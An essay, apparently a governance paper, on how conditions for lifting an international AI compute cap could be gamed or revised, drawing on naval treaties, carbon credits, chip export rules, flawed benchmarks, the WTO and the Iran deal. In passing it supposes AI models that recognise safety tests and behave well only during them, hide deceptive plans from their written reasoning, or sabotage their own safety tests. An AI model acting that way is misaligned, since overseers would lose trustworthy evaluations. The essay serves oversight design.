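In the regressional variant, scores depend partly on luck, so selecting for high scores also selects for luck. Suppose a treaty lifts restrictions on any model that gives no harmful answers to 200 test questions, and a laboratory's models each give harmful answers 1 percent of the time. Each model has about a 13 percent chance of passing (0.99²⁰⁰). If the laboratory submits 20 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is about 94 percent, even though that version is no safer than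 the others. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this variant as the easiest to beat, because a judge who knows how noisy a test is can correct for the noise. To do that here, the judge would need to know about all 20 submissions.

In the extremal variant, a relationship that held for ordinary cases fails for extreme ones. Researchers might find that when models below the compute cap plan to deceive, they almost always reveal the plan in their written reasoning. A treaty might then accept written reasoning that shows no such plan as evidence of honesty, but a much more capable model might be able to plan without writing anything down.

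In the causal variant, the regulator's own action breaks the relationship between the metric and what it was meant to measure. Suppose the models that avoid harmful answers are usually those their developers trained carefully. The treaty's technical body then requires every laboratory to install a filter that blocks harmful answers. Scores improve everywhere, but they no longer indicate which models were trained carefully.

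In the adversarial variant, somebody whose goals differ from the regulator's games the metric. A laboratory could train its model on leaked test questions. An incumbent could also game the test in the other direction. If the cap lifts only when every party's best model passes, a government that prefers the cap could make sure its own model fails. Manheim and Garrabrant also mention a supposed episode in colonial India in which the British paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it.

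A judge who says that laboratories have gamed a test should be able to say how, because the remedies differ. Counting all the submissions fixes the problem of laboratories reporting only their best ones, but it doesn't help if the questions leaked.

Raising the threshold can even make matters worse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats a score as *M* = *G* + *ξ*, where *G* is the true goal and *ξ* is the error. If the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law is very weak. But if enormous errors are common enough (if *ξ* has a power-law tail thicker than that of *G*), then among the top scores, higher scores go with lower values of *G*. A safety test could have such errors if a few dangerous models can recognise the test and behave perfectly until it ends. A judge who raised the pass mark from 95 to 99.9 percent might then reject many honest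 models and still pass the dangerous ones.

### Warship tonnage

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the navies of Britain, the United States, Japan, France and Italy by the weight of their ships. Britain and the United States could each keep 525,000 tons of battleships and battlecruisers, and Japan 315,000, with no new ship above 35,000 tons. Because navies had weighed their ships in different ways, the treaty defined a "standard displacement", the weight of a ship ready for sea with crew and ammunition but without fuel or reserve boiler water.

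The treaty capped cruisers at 10,000 tons each but didn't limit how many a navy could have, so all five navies built cruisers close to the cap. Italy cheated with its Zara class, which displaced more than 11,000 tons. The United States interpreted a clause about protecting existing ships from air and submarine attack as allowing two aircraft carriers to exceed the 33,000-ton limit by up to 3,000 tons.

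The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 counted a ship as an aircraft carrier only if it displaced more than 10,000 tons, so Japan designed a carrier of about 8,000 tons, the *Ryūjō*, that would not use up any of its carrier allowance. At the London conference of 1930, the five powers extended the definition to carriers of any size. Japan agreed, even though it was already building the *Ryūjō*. This is a good example of honest revision because the change closed a specific gap and the party that lost by it consented.

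The same conference produced a new metric that Japan also gamed. Britain, the United States and Japan limited their heavy cruisers, defined as cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan built the Mogami class, whose ships each had fifteen guns of exactly 6.1 inches but were designed to take 8-inch guns later. Japan swapped the guns after leaving the treaty system.

France and Italy refused the new cruiser limits. Japan's naval general staff objected bitterly because it had wanted 70 percent of American heavy-cruiser tonnage and got about 60. Japan gave notice in 1934 that it was leaving the Washington treaty. Its main complaint was the ratio between the navies, which better definitions would not have changed.

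### Paying factories to destroy a gas they make

The Clean Development Mechanism (CDM), part of the Kyoto Protocol, came closer to the cobra story. It gave projects in developing countries a credit for each tonne of carbon dioxide, or the equivalent in other gases, that they kept out of the atmosphere. Governments and companies in richer countries bought the credits to meet their own emissions limits.

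Some of the most profitable projects destroyed HFC-23, a waste gas from making the refrigerant HCFC-22. The rules treated one tonne of it as equivalent to 11,700 tonnes of carbon dioxide. Elektor Magazine's *EU fires first shot in new round of the global CO2 struggle* puts the price of a credit in late 2010 at about €12, so destroying a tonne of HFC-23 earned about €140,000. *The Net Emissions Impact of HFC-23 Offset Projects* (Munnings, Leard and Bento, 2016) puts the cost of the equipment at about $13.6 million, plus about $35,000 a year to run it. The CDM's technical advisers, the Meth Panel, acknowledged in their *Note on AM0001* that the credits could be worth more than the refrigerant.

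The advisers had seen early on that this could encourage factories to make more waste, and by its third version the crediting method had two caps. A factory could claim credits on no more refrigerant than it had made in its highest-output year between 2000 and 2004. It could claim for waste only up to 3 percent of the refrigerant's weight, or up to its lowest annual waste rate from those years if that was lower.

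The caps limited abuse, but they also gave factories a target. The panel found that twelve plants stopped production when they reached their refrigerant cap. The CDM Executive Board's *Executive summary of Methodology Panel Report on HFC-23 Issues*, from November 2010, reported that waste rates at most plants were converging on 3 percent, although many plants could have lowered them by running the process differently. Best practice was 1.4 percent. For every 100 tonnes of refrigerant, a waste rate of 3 percent earned 35,100 credits, worth about €421,000, while 1.4 percent earned 16,380, worth about €197,000. A plant that moved from 3 percent to best practice would have lost more than half of its income from credits.

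Schneider (2011), in *Perverse incentives under the CDM*, found that plants produced significantly less HFC-23 during periods when they could not claim credits for it. The panel accepted that the allegations were correct in the specific case but found that some plants behaved in the opposite way. A plant that stopped at its cap might have scheduled its annual maintenance for that time, and growing demand for refrigerant could explain some of the high output. The panel still recommended changing the method because it could not rule out that the method was awarding too many credits. At the time, the 19 projects accounted for 52 percent of all credits issued.

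The CDM's Executive Board adopted a revised method in November 2011, according to the UNFCCC, the UN climate body. The Board's *Draft revision to the approved baseline and monitoring methodology AM0001* would have cut the standard waste rate to 1 percent, or 1.2 percent for plants that also destroyed some gas without credit, and replaced the best past year's production with an average. EIA, a campaign group, said in *Massive Climate Subsidies to Super Greenhouse Gas Industry to Continue* (2011) that the adopted revision cut credits by two-thirds, but complained that it spared projects in their current crediting periods, some of which ran until 2016. The Board thus protected factories that had relied on the old terms but let the gaming continue for several more years.

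The draft also risked a ratchet effect like the one in Soviet factories. If a production line averaged less than the standard rate for even one month, that month's average would become its limit from then on. When crediting periods came up for renewal, the best monthly average at any registered plant could become the new standard for all of them.

The European Commission's *Commission Regulation (EU) No 550/2011* (2011) separately banned HFC-23 credits from the EU's carbon market from January 2013, along with credits for nitrous oxide from factories making adipic acid, an ingredient of nylon. European companies accounted for about three-quarters of demand for CDM credits, so the ban mattered more to many sellers than the Board's revision. The Commission argued that the credits encouraged factories to make as much refrigerant as the method allowed. It also argued, for reasons unrelated to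 gaming, that the scheme was drawing adipic acid production away from Europe and that the richer developing countries could pay for such cheap reductions themselves.

Enel, an Italian energy company and the largest buyer in the market, objected that the EU was changing the rules unilaterally. The manager of a Chinese nitrous oxide project called the ban discriminatory. CDM Watch, a campaign group that had exposed the problem, accused the Executive Board of giving in earlier to pressure from its Japanese, Chinese and Indian members. Elektor Magazine also reports that China hosted 80 percent of the HFC-23 projects and taxed their credit revenue at 65 percent. Nearly everyone in the dispute had money at stake, including the Europeans who were right about the incentives.

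A gamed metric can also be roughly accurate overall. Munnings and colleagues studied 12 projects in China and Mexico and compared the credits that plants should not have received with the real reductions for which they received none. They found that the two probably nearly cancelled out, because the caps denied credit for much of the gas that plants destroyed. If so, the method credited some false reductions but got the total about right, and a harsh correction could have made it less accurate.

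### A compute cap that loosens over time

A compute cap can stop serving its purpose even if nobody games it. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would achieve what took 27 times as much compute at the start. To keep the permitted capability constant, the Executive Council would have to cut the cap from 10²⁴ to about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP.

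This cut would only restore the original standard, but to an outsider it would look like a much harsher rule. A laboratory that had planned a run of 5 × 10²³ FLOP would suddenly find it illegal. The limit on unmonitored chips has the same problem. Scher and colleagues note that the cluster size at which monitoring is required would also shrink threefold each year, so after three years the limit of 16 H100 chips would have to fall to about 0.6 of one chip.

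Efficiency gains also change how much capability a promised lift adds. Suppose the treaty promises to raise the cap tenfold, to 10²⁵ FLOP, once a safety condition is met, and this happens after three years. Outsiders already have more capability than the treaty promised, because their 10²⁴ FLOP now does what took 2.7 × 10²⁵ at signing. To deliver exactly the promised capability, the council would have to lower the cap to 3.7 × 10²³. It could defend the arithmetic, but an outsider that had spent years meeting the condition would probably regard it as a swindle. The parties would need to say before signing whether they were promising a quantity of compute or a level of capability.

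The size of any correction depends on how fast algorithms improve, which researchers dispute. The threefold figure comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), in which Anson Ho and colleagues examined language models from 2012 to 2023. They estimated that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. In December 2025 Aaron Scher, the first author of the MIRI paper, published a quick analysis of newer models on the forum LessWrong. He estimated a rate of 16 to 60 times a year when he included improvements made after the main training run, but warned that the analysis might contain major mistakes.

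| Assumed yearly gain | What 10²⁴ FLOP is worth after three years | Cap that keeps capability constant |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times (halving every 14 months) | 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 × 10²³ |
| 3 times (the MIRI paper's figure) | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 3.7 × 10²² |
| 5.3 times (halving every 5 months) | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 6.8 × 10²¹ |
| 16 times (Scher's lower figure) | 4.1 × 10²⁷ | 2.4 × 10²⁰ |
| 60 times (Scher's higher figure) | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 4.6 × 10¹⁸ |

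Even within Ho's confidence interval, the strictest cap is about 25 times lower than the loosest. The last two rows extrapolate from a brief period of very fast catching up, and it would be rash to assume that pace could continue for three years under a treaty.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Hans Gundlach and colleagues, 2025), however, found that much of the historical gain came from methods that help more at larger scales, and that small models had improved far more slowly than earlier estimates implied. A cap that keeps everyone's models small might therefore need less correction. A cap combined with MIRI's restrictions on research might also need less.

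An incumbent could choose the estimate that suited it and cite a real study in support. Outsiders could check that estimate by asking for a demonstration. If the council claims that 10²⁴ FLOP today is equivalent to 2.7 × 10²⁵ at signing, it should be able to show that a newly trained model at the cap matches an older one trained with the larger amount of compute. Benchmarks for this comparison are imperfect, but the parties would at least have a test result to argue about.

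### American chip export thresholds

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export a chip to China if it could both exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more and score at least 4,800 on a measure of processing power. The score was the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handled.

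Nvidia's A100 exceeded both thresholds. Within weeks the company offered China the A800, essentially the same chip with its data link slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In 2023 it modified the H100 in much the same way to make the H800. Both new chips had the processing power of the originals for most AI work. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the model on which it built R1.

The department rewrote the rule in October 2023. It dropped the data-link threshold and set limits on processing power and on processing power per unit of chip area, partly so that companies couldn't get around the rule by combining many smaller chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licences. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368, just under one of the new limits of 2,400.

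Washington describes the rewrite as closing a loophole. Its stated purpose in 2022 was to keep advanced computing from China's military, and slowing a chip's data link did little to achieve that. In December 2023 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, warned chipmakers that if they redesigned a chip to get around a cut-off and it still enabled AI, she would put export controls on it the next day.

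Beijing describes the same events as containment. It accuses the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese companies, and it filed a complaint at the WTO in December 2022. Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, had given it some evidence that September, when he said the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in certain technologies and had to keep "as large of a lead as possible". If that is the purpose of the restrictions, the United States will eventually have to move any threshold that lets China catch up.

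The thresholds were never a lift condition, because Washington hadn't promised China anything in return for staying below them. Nvidia did rely on them commercially when it designed the A800 and H800. The four tests for telling goalpost-shifting from honest revision give a mixed answer about the 2023 rewrite:

- There was new information. The A800 had shown that a chip could satisfy the rule and still do most of what the rule was meant to prevent, although Washington knew this for nearly a year before it acted.
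- The change went against one American interest, since it cost Nvidia sales, but it served the larger interest in staying ahead.
- The timing fits both accounts, because a regulator can't close a loophole until somebody has used it.
- The new limits did not restrict what American companies could use at home.

This looks like an honest revision of a gamed metric when judged by Washington's stated purpose. But the dispute is about whether that was the real purpose, which can't be determined from the wording of the thresholds.

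Later policy fits neither account well. In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked the H20 by requiring a licence for it as well. By August it had agreed to allow sales in return for 15 percent of the revenue, and in December President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200 in return for 25 percent. The H200 scores about 15,800, nearly seven times as much as the H20. A rule issued in January 2026 let the department approve such chips case by case.

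A government set on containing China would hardly have done this, nor would one that took its original security purpose as seriously as it claimed. Officials argued that sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, which is not the purpose they gave in 2022. China discouraged its companies from buying. HotHardware reported in August 2026 that Nvidia's revenue forecast still included no data-centre sales there.

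An outsider under an AI treaty may find the reversals as worrying as the tightening. If a government can revise a threshold's purpose whenever its priorities change, the outsider can't plan around the number, even when it benefits from the latest change.

### Tests that fail innocently

Sometimes a test needs revising because it contains mistakes. SWE-bench Verified uses hidden tests to check whether AI models can fix 500 real software problems. OpenAI helped create it in 2024 by having programmers screen out bad problems from an earlier set. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit and said the benchmark no longer measured coding ability well. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* reports that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. OpenAI also examined 138 problems that models often failed and found that at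 least 59.4 percent had tests that rejected correct solutions.

That comes to about 82 problems, or one in six of the full set. A model that solved every problem correctly but did not know the hidden tests might score only about 84 percent. If a treaty had required 90 percent, laboratories could have passed most easily with models that had memorised the expected answers, and a rule against changing the test would have prevented anyone from fixing this.

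OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later in 2026 it audited that benchmark too and withdrew its support. OpenAI's own models were scored on both benchmarks. This doesn't make its findings wrong, and flawed tests lowered its competitors' scores as well. But its audit of SWE-bench Verified concentrated on problems that models failed, so it was likely to find tests that were too strict and to miss tests that accepted bad solutions. That bias may be tolerable in a ranking of coding models. If a safety restriction depended on the result, wrongly accepted solutions would be the more dangerous mistake, and a developer would have little reason to look for them.

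Epoch AI, the research group that runs the FrontierMath benchmark, corrected it in June 2026. Its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reports that the update addressed errors in 42 percent of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

Correcting a benchmark could reverse a treaty decision even though the model hadn't changed. Suppose a clause lifted restrictions on models that solved less than half of the hardest tier. A model that solved 22 of 50 problems would score 44 percent and qualify. If the correction removed seven problems, all of which the model had failed, its score would rise to 22 out of 43, or 51 percent, and the restrictions would stay. The developer would suspect a trick, even though the judge had only used a better answer key.

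Outside confirmation helps in such cases. Epoch has no model of its own in the rankings, and in September 2026 it rated SWE-bench Verified "Flawed", which supported OpenAI's judgment. However, OpenAI paid for much of the work on FrontierMath, Epoch's maths benchmark. Few people can write or check problems as hard as FrontierMath's, and AI companies are among the few organisations willing to pay them.

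## Treaty rules that limit later changes to a condition

Outsiders can rarely prove why a judge changed a condition, so they do better to limit, before they sign a treaty, what the judge can change later. There are at least six ways to do this, each of which prevents some kinds of goalpost-shifting but not others. Most also raise the risk of lifting a cap by mistake.

### Six safeguards and their costs

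An exhaustive list makes the written conditions sufficient, so the parties must lift the cap once those conditions are met. An incumbent then can't openly add a requirement, as the International Court of Justice ruled in 1948 about UN membership, but the incumbent can still stretch a listed term to cover a new demand. The drawback is that nobody can list a danger they haven't thought of. If researchers discovered after signing that models can pass hidden instructions to their successors, a judge bound by the list would have to ignore that discovery unless the treaty also allowed an emergency suspension. Finke suggests starting with the conditions that AI companies already publish as necessary for releasing a model, and he urges the companies to develop these into sufficient ones.

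Negotiators can also freeze definitions at signature and apply any change only to later applicants. This prevents a judge from making a condition stricter for someone who is already trying to meet it. It works well for carve-outs, where laboratories apply one at a time. A global cap has no individual applicants, so the nearest equivalent is to raise the cap in steps and apply a new definition only from the next step. Freezing doesn't help an outsider who faced too strict a definition from the start, and it keeps known loopholes open, as when factories went on earning HFC-23 credits until their crediting periods ended. Laboratories would also rush to apply before a stricter definition took effect.

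Using a judge who doesn't benefit from delay removes the most obvious motive for shifting the conditions. OpenAI and Microsoft tried this with their expert panel on AGI. The WTO's *Understanding on Rules and Procedures Governing the Settlement of Disputes* (1994) sets more detailed rules. Citizens of the countries in a dispute can't serve on its panel unless both sides agree, governments may not instruct panellists, and either side can ask the WTO's director-general to choose the panel if they can't agree on names within 20 days. Incumbents can still withhold money or evidence from a judge. An independent body may also come to favour the restriction if its staff would lose their jobs when the restriction ends. The safety drawback is that a government that sincerely fears a disaster loses its veto.

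Some treaties make it easier to tighten a restriction than to loosen it. The European Union does this to candidate countries, although the proposals for qualified-majority voting would reduce the difference. Requiring the same vote for both changes stops a majority from tightening a cap that only a unanimous vote can loosen. This achieves little if the vote must be by consensus, because a single incumbent can then keep whatever rule is already in place. It makes a real difference under majority voting, but it treats wrongly lifting a restriction and wrongly delaying its removal as equally bad, which few people worried about superintelligence would accept.

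Written reasons and deadlines make it harder to stall unnoticed, but a judge can still invent a respectable reason, and a deadline matters only if missing it has a consequence. In a WTO dispute, for example, a government has 10 days to answer a request for talks, and if it doesn't, the complainant can immediately request a panel. For AI, a short deadline could force a verdict before researchers have finished testing. The reasons might also have to describe how to defeat a safeguard, in which case the judge would need to keep that part confidential.

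A default that favours release is the strongest protection against delay, because an incumbent gains nothing by failing to decide. It is also the most dangerous of the six, since a cap could end because a committee couldn't agree on a date to meet. A fixed end date lifts the cap regardless of safety, but if the default applies only after an independent judge has found the condition met, a failure to decide just puts that finding into effect.

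### Reverse consensus at the World Trade Organization

The WTO's dispute system uses the safer default. Under the GATT, a government accused of breaking the rules could stop the other members from setting up a panel or adopting the panel's report. Since 1995, stopping either step has required all members to agree, a rule called reverse consensus. The winning side would have to agree to reject a ruling, so in practice members don't reject them.

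The WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel on American tariffs and the United States objected. Under the rules, the United States can block the request only once. If Brazil asks again at a later meeting, it gets its panel unless every member, including Brazil, opposes it.

But appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears appeals against panel rulings, still need ordinary consensus. The United States has blocked them, and since December 2019 the body has had too few members to hear a case. At the same November meeting, Colombia presented a proposal on behalf of 132 WTO members to start filling the vacancies, the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. A losing government can therefore block a ruling by appealing, as the United States did over its steel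 tariffs. Mail & Guardian's *Dispute resolution, digital trade and small business form key focus for WTO* (2026) counts 25 of these "appeals into the void".

The rest of the system still partly works. Many governments choose not to appeal so that rulings against them can take effect. Some members, including China, Brazil and the European Union, set up a substitute appeal procedure in 2020, but it binds only those who join. According to The Jakarta Post's *WTO chief urges Indonesia to join interim mechanism, insists priority reform* (2026), the WTO's director-general, Ngozi Okonjo-Iweala, calls it a myth that the system is not functioning, but thinks people are right to worry about appeals.

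The American complaint is about goalpost-shifting. The WTO's rules forbid rulings that add to or reduce members' rights and obligations. The US Trade Representative's *Report on the Appellate Body of the World Trade Organization* (2020) accuses the body of repeatedly failing to follow the agreed text, and in October 2026 American diplomats listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. Reverse consensus gave a losing government almost no way to correct a bad reading of the law. Members can adopt a binding interpretation by a three-fourths majority, but they have not used that power.

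An AI treaty with automatic verdicts would need a workable way to correct its judges, or a great power that kept losing might stop them from ruling. It would also need a default in case appointments stall. Judges could stay in office until replaced, or an outsider could fill empty seats, as the director-general does for WTO panels.

### Dates and inspectors in the Iran nuclear deal

In the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. The negotiators had to overcome the hold-up problem, since Iran would be dismantling equipment that it couldn't quickly replace. EEAS's *Annex V*, the deal's timetable as published by the European Union's diplomatic service, called for the Union to adopt a regulation ending its main economic sanctions, and for the United States to issue waivers, before Iran had finished its part. Both would take effect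 when the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verified that Iran had done what it promised, which happened in January 2016. Iran therefore didn't have to comply first and then depend on a favourable vote by 28 European governments.

The next stage, Transition Day, was to come eight years after the deal took effect, or when the IAEA reached its "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in Iran remained in peaceful activities, whichever was earlier. An early conclusion could bring the relief forward, but the lack of one couldn't delay it past 18 October 2023, so Iran was protected if inspectors kept asking for more tests.

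Britain, France and Germany nevertheless announced in September 2023 that they would keep their sanctions. The British foreign ministry (FCDO) published their reasons in *E3 statement ahead of Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action Transition Day* (2023). Iran had been breaking its commitments since 2019, its stock of enriched uranium was more than 18 times the permitted amount, and it had twice refused chances to return to the deal. The three governments had used the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020 without success. They promised to reverse their decision if Iran fully carried out its commitments.

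The Europeans relied on breaches of the original terms and asked for nothing new, so this doesn't look like goalpost-shifting. Iran could still object that Annex V tied the date for lifting sanctions to a set time or a finding by the inspectors, and that its breaches began only after the United States left the deal in 2018. The EEAS's *JCPoA* (2023) records that the participants still disagreed after consultations on the dispute.

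The default made a difference that October. USIP's *Timing of Key Sunsets in Nuclear Deal* notes that a set of UN restrictions on Iran's missile programme expired as scheduled. Those restrictions had an end date, so they lapsed without anyone having to act. European governments had to act to lift their own sanctions, so they could keep them by doing nothing.

Iran's sanctions relief could also be reversed, through a mechanism called snapback. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, any state in the deal could notify the Council of what it believed to be significant non-performance. Unless the Council then adopted a resolution within 30 days to continue the relief, the old UN sanctions returned. A permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution.

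Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback on 28 August 2025. According to the UN's account of the vote on 19 September, four of the fifteen Council members supported continuing the sanctions relief, nine voted against and two abstained. The resolution would therefore have failed even without a veto. A week later the Council rejected an extension by the same margin, and the sanctions returned at the end of the month.

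The sanctions returned three weeks before the resolution, including the snapback power, was due to expire on 18 October, so the three governments had to use the power before then or lose it. Britain said they had offered to extend the deadline if Iran resumed cooperation with inspectors, dealt with concerns about its uranium and returned seriously to negotiations. Iran's representative answered that the resolution's timelines were "not suggestions". An AI cap with a firm end date could create the same pressure. A worried government might declare an emergency in the last month because it could not do so afterwards.

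Russia and China don't accept that the sanctions came back, and say they ended for good on 18 October 2025. The National's *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring of Iran sanctions* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the two countries vetoed renewing the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions. They had already rejected eight candidates for the panel, and the committee in charge had no chair. Britain insists that the sanctions still bind every UN member. The default determined the legal position for the governments that accept it, but it couldn't make the others help enforce the sanctions.

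The resolution also has a rule that would suit exemptions from AI restrictions. States that wanted to take part in certain nuclear activities with Iran sent proposals to a commission of the deal's participants. If the commission recommended approval, that recommendation took effect unless the Security Council voted to reject it within five working days, so the Council could not delay a proposal by staying silent. The commission could still be slow, because the resolution only "requests" a response within 20 working days.

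### Finke's five-year design

Finke would give the parties a limited time to write the conditions for lifting the cap, rather than fix them at signature. The cap would start at once and the agreement would end after five years. During that time the parties would set up an organisation to propose conditions and later judge whether the world had met them. The conditions would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. If the parties couldn't settle on conditions within five years, they could agree to extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

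Finke wants the parties to approve the conditions because the organisation might otherwise choose ones that are too lax or too strict. His proposal also lets a party withdraw after extraordinary events if it gives four months' notice. The fastest frontier data centre so far took roughly that long to build, so the signatories should have time to respond if an outside country starts to catch up. He would drop the withdrawal clause if no such country existed.

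An incumbent that likes the cap could stall by arguing over the organisation's budget and staff for four years, so that no proposal is ready in the fifth. It could also call every proposal too lax and then present a two-year extension as the only responsible choice. Finke doesn't rule out further extensions. His outline also has no rule for changing the conditions once the parties have accepted them, so an incumbent could reopen them later. He suggests letting a subset of signatories approve the conditions if unanimity seems too unlikely, but the incumbents would probably insist on belonging to it.

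An even simpler option for a party that wants an early end is to reject the conditions and refuse an extension, since the agreement ends after five years unless the parties agree to extend it. The party could also demand very weak conditions in return for its consent. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, a refusal keeps the cap in place. Finke himself warns that developers who expect a fixed time limit to run out could use the remaining time to prepare for a burst of development, and that its expiry would give lobbyists a date to aim for.

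One fix would be to allow only one extension and use it to break the deadlock. If the parties still disagreed after five years, each side could submit a final draft of the conditions, and independent arbitrators would have to choose one without changing it. American baseball settles salary disputes this way. Each side has a reason to submit a moderate draft, since an extreme one is likely to lose. The cap would stay in place during the two-year extension, and the conditions would be settled by the end of it. However, some states might refuse to sign because the treaty would leave such a large decision to arbitrators.

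### One condition, redrafted

The second lift condition that Scher and colleagues list is an "established consensus about the efficacy of ASI-alignment methods" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). The version below turns this condition into a clause. It covers only a tenfold rise in the cap, from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP, because researchers can judge the next step better than superintelligence. The numbers are invented, and negotiators would dispute all of them.

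| Part | Draft clause |
|---|---|
| Metric | The number of panel members who are at least 99.9 percent confident that the methods in the annex will keep a model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP under human control |
| Threshold | At least 96 of 120 members, including at least 40 of the 60 alignment specialists, on each of two panels; "no opinion" counts as no |
| Procedure | A technical office draws both panels by lot from a public register of published researchers, with at most 12 members of each from any one country. Employees and shareholders of AI developers may give evidence but not vote. Ballots are secret |
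| Judge | Five certifiers from five countries check the procedure and count the votes, deciding by majority. They serve until replaced, and the president of the International Court of Justice fills any seat left empty for 20 days |
| Deadline | A verdict with written reasons within 180 days of any party's application; if the certifiers miss it, five alternates have 60 days. After a refusal, nobody may apply again for two years |
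| Default | After a favourable verdict, the cap rises in 90 days unless two thirds of the parties vote to reject it. Without a verdict, the cap stays |
| Revision | Two thirds of the parties may change any part, in either direction, but only for later rises. If new evidence suggests that a listed method fails, the certifiers may suspend this rise for up to 180 days, once for each new piece of evidence, while two fresh panels vote. If either falls short, the rise is cancelled. No other condition applies |

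Requiring two panels makes it less likely that an application passes by luck. Suppose only 75 percent of the researchers on the register would vote yes. If the office drew 120 of them at random, a single panel would have about a 12 percent chance of reaching 96 votes, ignoring the separate threshold for specialists. Over five applications, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 47 percent. If two panels both had to reach 96, the chance would fall to about 1.5 percent for one application and 7 percent over five. If 85 percent of the register would vote yes, both panels would still reach 96 about nine times in ten. A second panel does not protect against an error that most researchers share.

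The limit on members from one country also keeps any single government from having a veto. If 40 of the 120 members came from one country and its government ordered them all to vote no, there could be at most 80 yes votes, short of the 96 needed. If only 12 came from that country, the proposal could still pass with yes votes from 89 percent of the other members. But if the United States and China both gave such orders, all 96 of the other members would have to vote yes. Secret ballots make the orders harder to enforce, especially for researchers who live abroad. A drawback of the limit is that it underrepresents both countries, which each have far more than a tenth of the world's leading AI researchers.

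### Four attempts to stop the lift

Suppose that 101 members of each panel vote yes, and the United States proposes raising the threshold from 96 to 108. The change would need the support of two thirds of the parties, and it would apply only to the next rise, so the current rise would still go ahead. If 96 was too low, the parties would have to accept it for one step unless two thirds of them voted to reject the panels' verdict, which an incumbent couldn't do alone.

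The condition is harder to reinterpret because the panels answer a printed question and the certifiers only count the votes. The invented survey in the discussion of "broad scientific consensus" allowed eight readings. If the panels split as the researchers in that survey did on whether superintelligence can be done safely, 54 of the 60 general researchers and 36 of the 60 specialists would vote yes. With 90 yes votes in total, the condition would fail on both thresholds, and nobody could choose a more convenient reading.

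Governments would probably then dispute who belongs on the register. A government could fund new journals, publish hundreds of loyal authors in them and claim that these authors were alignment specialists. Naming the qualifying journals when the treaty is signed would prevent this, but the list would be out of date within a few years. An incumbent could also withhold test results from the panels, leaving many members with no opinion, which counts as a "no". To prevent that, the technical office would need its own access to the evidence.

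If China asked for a plan to deal with unemployment before it would allow the rise, the other parties could answer by citing the last sentence of the clause. The clause would help only if the whole treaty followed the same approach. If the MIRI list's phrase "with due caution" were a separate requirement alongside it, an incumbent would ignore the clause and use the vague phrase to stall. Every condition on the list would need its own metric and judge. The 2012 benchmarks for the poorest WTO applicants had this weakness, because they limited demands on tariffs but not on rules.

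In a real emergency, a laboratory might report, 60 days after a favourable verdict, that a model trained with one of the listed methods had been sabotaging its own safety tests. The certifiers would suspend the rise in the cap and send the new evidence to new panels, which would apply the same condition as before. The cap would rise if the panel members still had enough confidence in the methods, and would otherwise stay at 10²⁴.

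An incumbent might present weak evidence to get a delay. In the earlier worked example, the incumbent gained 30 a year from delay and lost 50 once if it damaged its reputation. A 180-day suspension would be worth about 15 to it, so it would benefit from a false alarm only if few people recognised it as one. To get another suspension, it would have to convince three of the five certifiers again with new evidence. A judge elected by the incumbents would make this much easier, so the rule on appointments probably matters more than the length of the suspension.

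The clause works much less well in an emergency after the cap has risen. The treaty could include a provision like snapback and forbid new runs above 10²⁴, but laboratories would already have trained larger models, and some might have published the weights. Cautious drafters would therefore require the larger models allowed by each increase to stay inside monitored facilities until some time had passed without trouble.

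### Objections to binding the judge

Scher and colleagues point out that a mistaken lift may be irreversible, unlike a mistaken delay. That is a good reason for the 99.9 percent figure, the second panel, and keeping the cap if no verdict arrives, but it doesn't follow that the judge should be free to make the condition stricter later. If each year of delay loses 10 units of benefit and a disaster would do 1,000 units of harm, another year of waiting is worthwhile only if the judge learns enough in that year to cut the chance of disaster by more than one percentage point.

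But people who value humanity's whole future would put the harm of extinction far above 1,000. At 100,000, waiting would be worthwhile if it cut the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, and almost any research could do that. Someone with this view should want a very high bar in the treaty text, and might reasonably refuse any default that favours release, even after a verdict. However, outsiders may not sign a treaty on those terms, or may sign it and cheat. An excessively cautious clause would then protect the world less than an imperfect one.

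Capture is a more practical worry. AI companies employ or fund much of the field, and barring their current employees from voting doesn't exclude people who hope to work for them next year. Researchers whose grants depend on alignment remaining unsolved may have the opposite interest. Drawing panels by lot makes it expensive to buy a majority, and secret ballots prevent a buyer from checking how people voted. Neither safeguard helps if the whole profession shares the same interest. Finke thinks a survey of American and Chinese experts today would yield many contradictory answers and no clear majority. That suggests companies haven't yet captured the field, but also that the condition is far from being met.

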